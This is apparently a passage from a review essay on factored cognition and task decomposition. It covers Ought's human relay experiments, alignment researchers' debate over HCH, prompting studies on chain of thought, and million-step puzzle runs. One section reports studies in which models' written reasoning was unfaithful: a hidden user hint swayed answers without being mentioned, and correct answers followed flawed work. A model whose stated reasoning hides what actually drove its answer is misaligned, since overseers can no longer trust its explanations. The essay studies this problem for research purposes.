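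Ought reported that three habits seemed to help. Players used part of their turn to simplify things for the next person, wrote tests for subproblems, and kept a task list that separated jobs ready to start from those still too vague. A good test might have saved the 41-player chain. A language model would spend much less time reading than these players did, but it could inherit a wrong line of code just as easily.

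### Who splits the work

Relay players could read everything their predecessors had left. In the same period, Ought tested a stricter form of factored cognition with Mosaic, a web app that showed each participant one question from a tree of questions. The participant could answer it or write subquestions for others. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per turn.

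A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours of factored work, or at least six times as long. The groups finished only a few questions in the time available. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also thought the 90-second limit had made people work frantically, which made the problem unnecessarily hard. It became more optimistic about limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

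In both experiments, the participants had to work out how to split the problem while they were solving it. The overhead can be much smaller when someone has done part of that work beforehand. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues) describes a system in which a client first specifies a program's main functions and data types. The system then gives each worker one function or test to work on for up to ten minutes. It also creates new tasks as the code changes. For example, if someone adds an input to a function, the system assigns other workers to update every place that uses the function. Two small crowds completed 1,008 of these tasks and produced 490 lines of code and 149 tests. That is about two tasks per line of code, although many tasks went into testing and review.

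In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza made the kind of comparison that the relay lacked. They randomly assigned 28 developers to work alone in an ordinary programming environment or in crowds of seven on short, self-contained tasks. Everyone worked for four hours on a small service for an online shop. Individual developers were less productive in the crowds by a factor of 1.3, but a crowd progressed 5.76 times as fast as one developer working alone. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced the code found no significant difference in quality.

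The small loss is encouraging for composition, but it excludes the design effort needed to prepare the work for splitting. The experiment also left out maintenance, meaning changes to existing software. A programmer adding a second currency to a working shop, for example, spends much of the week finding out which parts of the code the change affects. The factor of 1.3 is therefore roughly the loss from short shifts after someone has found a good way to divide the job.

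The same arrangement has worked outside programming. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes a Carnegie Mellon system in which non-experts researched and wrote coherent reports, although only a computer kept track of the whole project.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In its next published experiment, in January 2020, Ought asked people to check reasoning instead of producing it. If people can reliably judge a long argument in pieces, they can supervise work that none of them could follow as a whole.

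An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, but not the review, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged every step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

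Ought collected 2,722 judgments and compared three depths of argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim and performed at chance. They gave true and false claims the same median probability, 50%, and guessed right on 20 of 51 claims when they had to choose. The table shows how well the procedure sorted the claims at each depth.

| Depth | What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
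|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining judgments separately for each depth, after seeing the data. With settings chosen this way, even the uninformed judges reach 55%, mostly because the procedure rejects nearly every claim and about half the claims are false. Under the most accurate setting at depth 2, roughly the most sceptical judge decided each step. Under two other settings, accuracy at that depth fell to 59% and 55%.

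The results are so sensitive because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average probability they gave to a false claim was usually above 50%. Averaging more opinions would not remove that bias.

The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for composition, since deeper trees are supposed to let limited judges handle harder arguments. The procedure got 33 of 51 claims right at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few claims. Some depth-2 judges also saw slightly more text. The experiment shows that people can catch some bad steps without the full context, but it gives no evidence that adding levels helps.

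Some errors came from splitting up the text. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature adults. His full review made this fairly clear, but the evidence was scattered over several passages, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters.

In another case, four subclaims established that a film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite a ban in China. The judges accepted the conclusion that the reviewer was glad its *political statement* had spread, but the reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in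 the review described it.

### Whether organisations are evidence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, argued in 2022 that people are bad at factoring problems and that anyone who had worked at a sizeable company should already know this. He thinks good interfaces are scarce, where an interface is a place to divide a problem so that the people on each side need to know little about the other. People have had good reasons to look for such interfaces for centuries. In one of his examples, a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract than the two of them together.

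Adding more helpers may not fix this either, because someone who knows too little to tell a real expert from a fake one probably can't tell which adviser to trust on that question. An engineer in the same debate said that a team of ten can design something better than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and so come to share knowledge of the whole design. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, on this view. For example, the best fix for a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, and nobody will see that if one group knows only about lasers and another only about algorithms.

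Wentworth also cited the relay. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in five minutes. This second-hand account is more negative than Ought's own, which describes ten-minute turns and includes chains where players clearly built on earlier work. If it is accurate for any of the four solved problems, composition contributed little to those solutions.

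Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that employees have different interests, unlike copies of one person. Economic theories of why organisations waste effort depend heavily on these differing interests. Companies also have to limit how many coordinators they employ, while HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves, can have any number. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. He expects some failures to remain even in a tree of well-meaning copies. For example, a worker far down might send up a message that seems urgent and persuasive but is wrong, and everyone above might pass it on.

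Dai's reply weakens the analogy with companies but doesn't show that composition works, and Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons. Wentworth's startups are better evidence than large bureaucracies because the people in them come closer to sharing goals. But this evidence comes from one person's recollections, and even a loyal colleague is a different person with different knowledge.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that small groups can't test very large trees. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 10³⁰ workers. The longest relay had 41 people. Before anyone played, Shah predicted a slowdown of more than fiftyfold on a hard Project Euler problem, which meant over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. Shah and Wentworth both expected the relay to go badly, so its result does little to settle their disagreement.

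Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that things improve at a size nobody has tried. That is a fair objection to relying on huge trees, but it is weaker against Shah's other point, that copies of one model need to work out how to collaborate well only once, while a company has to teach its methods to every new employee. Wentworth accepted this and said that testing it on people should be a high priority. The relay tested this poorly because most players were strangers who took only a few turns. By the time of its progress report, Ought had started running relays with fixed teams.

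## Prompting experiments with chain of thought and subquestions

Researchers can run something like the relay on a language model without recruiting anyone, and every copy of the model has the same knowledge and habits. Between 2020 and 2023, they tried many ways of getting models to solve problems in short steps by changing only the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. Current models are far more capable, but these experiments are still the cleanest evidence about composition. The models had learned to imitate text, and some had preference training, but their developers reported none of the outcome training that later became standard.

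### Writing out the steps

A few-shot prompt shows a model several solved examples and then a new question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use an example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first shows that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

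The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The table shows the share of problems each model solved. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

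| Model | Preference training | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 | No | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA, 137 | No | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM, 8 | No | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 | No | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 | No | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | No | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), 175 | Presumably | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The gain depends heavily on model size. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and writing out the steps lowered scores for most models below 10 billion parameters. The gain does not come from preference training, since the largest PaLM model and Codex gained more than GPT-3 did. The largest PaLM model slightly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model trained on this benchmark and paired with a second model that checked its solutions.

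On another collection of word problems, the largest PaLM model solved 94% of the one-step problems whether it was prompted to answer at once or to write out the steps. On the multi-step problems, writing out the steps raised its score from 42% to 95%. It could already do the individual calculations, and writing them down let it use one result in the next.

Extra computation alone does not explain the gain from chain of thought. When LaMDA printed a row of dots before its answer, it solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems, about the same as with the ordinary prompt. Giving the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Both results fit the theorems on written steps, in which each token records something that later steps use.

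### Voting over many attempts

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a slip in arithmetic or a missing step. If such slips are random, another attempt may avoid them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) therefore sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for the largest PaLM model and from 60.1% to 78.0% for code-davinci-002, neither of which had preference training. UL2 improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

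Voting works when the wrong chains give many different answers, so that the correct one is the most common. If 40% of the chains reach the correct answer, 9, and the rest divide equally among six wrong answers, 9 wins even though most chains are wrong. But if 40% still reach 9 while half misread the question in the same way and answer 27, the vote will go to 27 however many chains the model writes.

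Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain, adjusted for length, scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, so the model's confidence was little help in picking out good chains. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Forty versions of the currency code would all differ, so a developer would need tests to choose among them. More elaborate ways of sampling from base models have since rivalled outcome training on some benchmarks.

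### Solving easier subproblems first

Chain-of-thought prompting works poorly on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. To address this, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) has the model first break the problem into a list of easier subproblems. A program then poses the subproblems in order, adding each answer to the text before the next question, and finishes with the original problem. Each call is short but can use every earlier answer.

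In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The examples in the prompts had two or three words. With a chain of thought, code-davinci-002 got 84% of four-word lists right but only 32% of twelve-word lists. With least-to-most prompting, it got 94% and 74%. If each word counts as one step, the success rate per word fell from 95.8% on four-word lists to 90.9% on twelve-word lists with a chain of thought, and from 98.5% to 97.5% with least-to-most prompting. The model rarely picked a wrong letter, and most of its remaining mistakes came from joining the pieces, such as dropping a letter.

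The largest gain was on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands that need longer sequences than the training examples, code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 16.2% with a chain of thought to 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 reached 76%. However, Zhou and colleagues had written 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of command, and eight more to show how to split them. As in the microtask programming experiments, people had found a good way to divide the work before it began.

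On GSM8K, where it is less obvious how to split a problem, least-to-most prompting raised the score only from 60.9% to 62.4%. The gain was larger on problems with at least five steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%. When a person wrote the split, the model could solve almost all the problems it had previously failed, which suggests that it had trouble finding the subproblems rather than solving them.

### A small trial of factored cognition

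EleutherAI, a research collective that builds open language models, tested factored cognition on the original GPT-3, a base model. In the simpler task, GPT-3 evaluated nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 by rewriting the expression after each operation. With one level of nesting, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, its accuracy was 17% with rewriting and 2% without. Adding blank spaces to give the direct answers more computation made them slightly less accurate.

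If each level had the same 66% chance of success, three levels would succeed 29% of the time, but the actual rate was 17%. Longer expressions made every step harder, because GPT-3 had to copy everything it hadn't yet evaluated. The share of badly formed answers, often with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%.

A branching version came closer to Ought's idea. Each function depended on two values of the function below it, so the number of questions roughly doubled at each level. GPT-3 worked out which values it needed in one call and combined them in another. It scored 22% with one level, 5.7% with two and 0.9% with three, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% when it answered directly. These scores may understate what GPT-3 could do, because the published prompt for combining values contains mistakes, including an example that turns 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 into 35 + 38 instead of 32 + 44.

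Splitting problems into steps raised the success rate several-fold, but it was still low. On harder word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22%, close to the 20% expected by chance, with or without worked examples. EleutherAI suspected that the examples left out the difficult steps, such as recognising that a problem calls for distance = speed × time.

### Facts that a model knows but doesn't combine

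A model can get every step right separately and still fail to combine them. For example, it may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971, but give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those whose parts it gets right. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) credits the finding to Press and colleagues, who tested GPT-3 models in 2022 on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts.

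Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models with facts, arithmetic and word puzzles. The gap fell from 72% to 39% as the Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and each increase in size helped less than the last. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

These models had to answer immediately, combining the two facts in a single pass. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The gap for DeepSeek's reasoning model was 31%, compared with 41% for the company's ordinary model. Both reasoning models also had outcome training, so the comparison can't isolate how much of the improvement came from writing out the reasoning.

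Models sometimes reach a correct answer without using the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate steps in the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared partway through the computation. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no sign of the director. Prompting a model to take the steps one at a time can therefore make it do worse. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes cases in which a model answers a question correctly when asked directly but fails when it follows a correct breakdown, because it doesn't know one of the intermediate facts.

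### Multiplication with more digits

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all with preference training, on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT solved 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems and GPT-4 solved 59%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all three tasks as the problems grew. Worked examples in the prompt raised the scores, but not on the largest problems.

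They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on the kinds of problems it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Feng and colleagues' small models had handled problems only slightly longer than those in training.

Dziri and colleagues broke each solution into single operations to find where it went wrong. Errors usually came more often from correct operations on wrong earlier results than from new mistakes. They also proved that if each step fails with probability ε, and a later step repairs the damage with probability at most c, the success rate on very long problems is at most c/(c + ε). If ε is 1%, that limit is 9% when c is 0.1% and 90% when c is 9%. Their pessimism about long problems depends on assuming that repair happens only by luck, which is reasonable for a model multiplying in a single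 pass but not for a scaffold that runs tests.

The models that collapsed were from 2023, but Raju and Netrapalli found in 2026 that the accuracy of much stronger models also falls with length. Another result is more worrying for anyone who wants to supervise the steps. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct answers followed written work that contained at least one error, which means it had reached those answers in some other way.

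### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether isolating the steps makes reasoning more faithful, and how much accuracy this loses. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions to a preference-trained model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3.

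For example, one question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With a chain of thought, the model reasons freely and then answers. In a second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in the same text. In factored decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and answers each one in a separate call that includes neither the original question nor the other subquestions. It can then ask more subquestions, and in a final call it uses the collected results to answer the original question.

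The study measured faithfulness in three main ways:

- **Truncation.** The researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first few steps, it probably didn't need the rest.
- **Inserted mistakes.** They put an error into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed.
- **A misleading hint.** They added a remark that the user believed a particular wrong answer. The model never mentioned the hint in the reasoning they inspected, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

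| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, same context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a misleading hint, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Having the model write subquestions lowered accuracy very little, but answering each one in isolation, called factored decomposition, lowered it by another 3.8 percentage points. Examples without any reasoning gave 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the gain from a chain of thought. On elementary science questions, it scored 85.7%, below the 88% from examples without reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again.

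Isolation provided most of the protection against the hint, because the user's remark can't influence a call that doesn't include it. Most of the sensitivity to inserted mistakes came from the subquestion format. This sensitivity is good for oversight because it shows that the written steps affect the answer, but it also means a wrong step often makes the answer wrong. A model that corrected the inserted mistake would look less faithful on this measure.

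The loss in accuracy was modest on questions that need only a few facts. The study used one model and mostly short questions, so it can't show how the loss grows with the length of a task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to answer through subquestions might reduce the loss.

### Recursive splitting since 2025

Later work lets the model decide how far to split a problem. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, which had preference training. The model either classifies a problem as simple enough to solve or splits it into subproblems, then repeats this step for each subproblem. Other calls to the model merge the answers. Each subproblem must include all the information needed to solve it, except that it can refer to another subproblem's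 answer.

If nobody repairs mistakes, the success rate is the chance of a correct split, times the chance of a correct merge, times the chance of solving every part. Suppose the split and the merge each succeed 95% of the time and the model solves each of two halves 90% of the time. The full procedure then succeeds about 73% of the time, so splitting helps only if the model would solve the undivided problem less often than that.

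Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues gave each method similar amounts of computation and found that splitting the task did better than a chain of thought with voting only above a certain length. For joining letters, that length was between 20 and 50 words when the prompt showed examples of the task, and between 10 and 20 words when it showed only other tasks. For replacing words with their lengths and reversing the list, it was between five and seven words.

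Splitting could not outperform solving the problem directly in this way if accuracy followed pⁿ, so the crossings fit better with Raju and Netrapalli's curve, under which shorter texts help. The prompt also included an instruction to fix mistakes when merging answers. When a subproblem went badly wrong, the model sometimes ignored the pieces and solved the whole problem directly, as one relay player reportedly did.

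*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applied recursion to texts too long for a model to read well. The scaffold stores the text outside the prompt, and the model writes code that searches it and sends pieces to other model calls. On a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself. With the stored text but no further model calls, it scored 43.9. One level of calls, to the smaller GPT-5-mini, raised the score to 58, and three levels raised it to 76.

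Storing the text accounted for most of the gain on some other tasks. On questions about 1,000 documents, more text than GPT-5 could take in at once, the scaffold scored 88% without further calls and 92% with three levels. With Qwen3-Coder, adding a level of calls lowered the score on questions about software from 66% to 56%. Both models had outcome training, so the results don't show what recursion would do for a model trained only by imitation.

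The split also has to produce subtasks that the system can carry out. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organises an agent's tools by function and uses that structure to guide the splitting. The paper reports success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than those of the methods it compares against.

Other researchers have moved from prompting to training. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) study models that learn to open a fresh context for a subproblem and return only its answer. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that delegate to copies of themselves, so outcome training also shapes how they split tasks.

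### What a prompt can show

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so when a few examples raise PaLM's score on word problems from 18% to 57%, imitation training must already have given it most of the abilities those solutions need. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have worked. Wei and colleagues tried to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them couldn't, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. On a coin-flip task, examples written by different people produced scores from 71% to 99.6%.

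The prompt writers also did some of the composing. Zhou and colleagues found that examples of splitting maths problems didn't teach a model to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They also observed that finding the right split of a maths problem essentially solves it.

Most of the tasks were short as well. Even with least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 solved fewer than half of the GSM8K problems that took five or more steps. The currency job is far longer, and the programmer learns what many of its steps should be only after taking earlier ones. Eight worked examples can't teach a model much about how to split a job like that.

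## Puzzle experiments that give each move to a separate model call

With a puzzle, researchers can decide in advance how to split the task, so the experiment tests only whether a model can carry out a very long series of short steps without a mistake. The usual choice is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 1,048,575 for 20.

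Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the solution, but a two-sentence rule gives the right move in every position, so each move stays about as easy. A program can also check each move. In real work, length and difficulty are rarely this separate. A programming job that takes 300 commands is usually harder than one that takes 30 in ways besides its length.

### Whole solutions in one reply

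Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked models to write out complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They compared reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, with standard versions of the same models. The reasoning models solved longer puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely changed the results, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the moves rather than finding a plan.

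Critics disputed what the collapse meant. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed it to limits on reply length and flaws in the tests, including puzzles with no solution. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the largest Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, when the model still had plenty of room left in its reply.

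If a model got about 98% of its moves right throughout, it would typically make its first mistake around that point. But it would also fail nearly half of the 31-move puzzles, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every time in its reasoning mode. So the error rate per move seems to rise as the puzzle gets longer.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the cause with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers name one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, even without writing out any reasoning. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

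Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an old mistake didn't count again. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model sees. When they made every earlier answer correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as they inserted more wrong answers, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect.

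Imitation training may be the reason, because a model that has learned to predict how a text continues will tend to follow a record full of errors with another error. The kart driver in Ross and colleagues' experiments failed because it got into positions that its examples didn't cover. The model here can do the addition, but an error-filled record makes it less likely to do it correctly.

By contrast, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Outcome training may have shifted these models from producing likely continuations towards producing correct answers. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Ordinary models prompted to write a chain of thought still made more errors after seeing errors, so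 written reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference.

A scaffold can provide some of the same protection without training. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lasted considerably longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, because each turn depends only on the latest total. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, and taking a majority vote in each turn helped only a little.

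The researchers also reviewed annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that repeated or snowballing mistakes of this kind appeared in about 20% of the failures on one benchmark and 48% on another. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear in such tasks which step was wrong.

Outcome-trained models can also complete many steps without a scaffold. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, GPT-5 added up the values of 2,176 words in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Large models that answered without written reasoning failed with more than six words.

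### A million moves without a mistake

If a model's own record leads it astray, a scaffold can start every move with a clean page. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their procedure for each move was as follows:

1. Show a new model call the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and ask for the next move and the position it leads to.
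2. Discard the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
3. Count each remaining reply as a vote, and keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. Give the winning move and position to the call that handles the next move.

The voting rule works like a bet that continues until one side is k ahead. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For a job of s steps, the chance that every vote comes out right is

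P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With k = 1, the first reply decides each step, and the formula reduces to pˢ. Raising the required lead k by one vote divides the odds of a wrong winner by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 99%. The table applies the formula to a million steps with p = 99%.

| Required lead, k | Steps decided wrongly | Chance of a flawless million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
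| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

The expected cost of the whole job is about

c·s·k / (v(2p − 1))

where c is the price of one call and v is the share of replies that survive the checks. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s·log s. At 99% per reply, a lead of five would be enough for a 90% chance of getting through a billion steps. That job would be a thousand times as long as the one in the table, but each step would need only about one more vote.

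Under this formula, giving each call more moves is much less efficient. If one call handles m moves, a vote is useful only when all m are right, so the compute needed rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At 99% accuracy per move, that factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000, although somewhat smaller voting leads are then enough.

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated several models' error rates by testing them on random moves. The rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, which one would expect if accumulated text causes many of the errors in long solutions. They chose OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini because it was the cheapest commercial model for a reliable run. They calculated that a lead of three would give it at least a 95% chance of success, which implies an error rate below about 0.4% per move.

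The system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A single flawless run can't confirm a 95% success rate, since a system that succeeded one time in three would also sometimes produce one. The number of undecided moves also shrank exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the formula predicts, which is stronger evidence for the theory than one success.

Some moves were harder than others for no obvious reason; move 10,241, for example, needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, overlooked the only legal move of a small disk, and moved disk 13 instead.

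Discarding suspicious replies helped with such moves. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for short replies but rose to about one in 10 once a reply passed 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model misread the position early on and then reasoned in circles until it ran out of space. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. But discarding replies with formatting faults, instead of repairing them, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the moves where voting is most likely to fail.

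### What the model did not have to work out

People supplied much of what made this possible. The prompt contained the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The designers also chose to treat each move as one step. The only information each call needed about the million-move job was the previous move and three short lists of numbers.

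Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution, and say that they tested only execution. Their method also requires that a correct answer be likely at every step and that no wrong answer be more likely. They leave open which important problems can be broken into such steps.

Making one move at a time isn't enough by itself. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) also had models attempt the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, with a program reporting the new position after each move. Unlike the million-move system, it showed the model its full history of moves and used no voting or stated strategy. Performance collapsed with fewer disks than when the models wrote the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops. The experiment used single runs of two models and differed from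 the million-move system in several ways, so it doesn't show which difference mattered most.

The complete description of the position matters more as the number of handoffs grows. If one handoff in 10,000 lost something that a later call needed, a million-step job would practically never succeed, however good the voting was. Anchan and Sen's *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares this loss with the benefit of a fresh start. In their test, a model reconciled a ledger of transactions, either in one continuous run or as a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and wrote a summary for the next. They predicted from separate measurements that the chain would do better on ledgers of more than about 10 transactions, and it did at 20, 50 and 100.

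So starting fresh can be worthwhile even with an imperfect summary, at least over a hundred steps. The currency job would need much more detailed notes than a ledger.

In a small experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model do the splitting. Some model calls propose ways to break a multiplication problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each half. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached about 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a well-known method of splitting, so this is a much easier test than deciding how to divide a real project.

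### Moves that fail more than half the time

Voting fails when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake. Suppose a puzzle has 195 moves, and the model gets 194 of them right every time but the remaining one only 40% of the time. If all the wrong replies agree, a vote with a required lead of three picks the right move at the hard step only 23% of the time, and raising the lead to ten reduces this to less than 2%. Using the model's average success rate of 99.7%, the formula would predict almost certain success with a lead of three.

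In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found moves like this in Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with a row of n red checkers, an empty cell and n blue checkers, and the player must swap the two colours. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n = 13.

As in the million-move experiment, the prompt explained the strategy and each call made one move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time. In Checkers Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got some moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong that often with 15 checkers of each colour.

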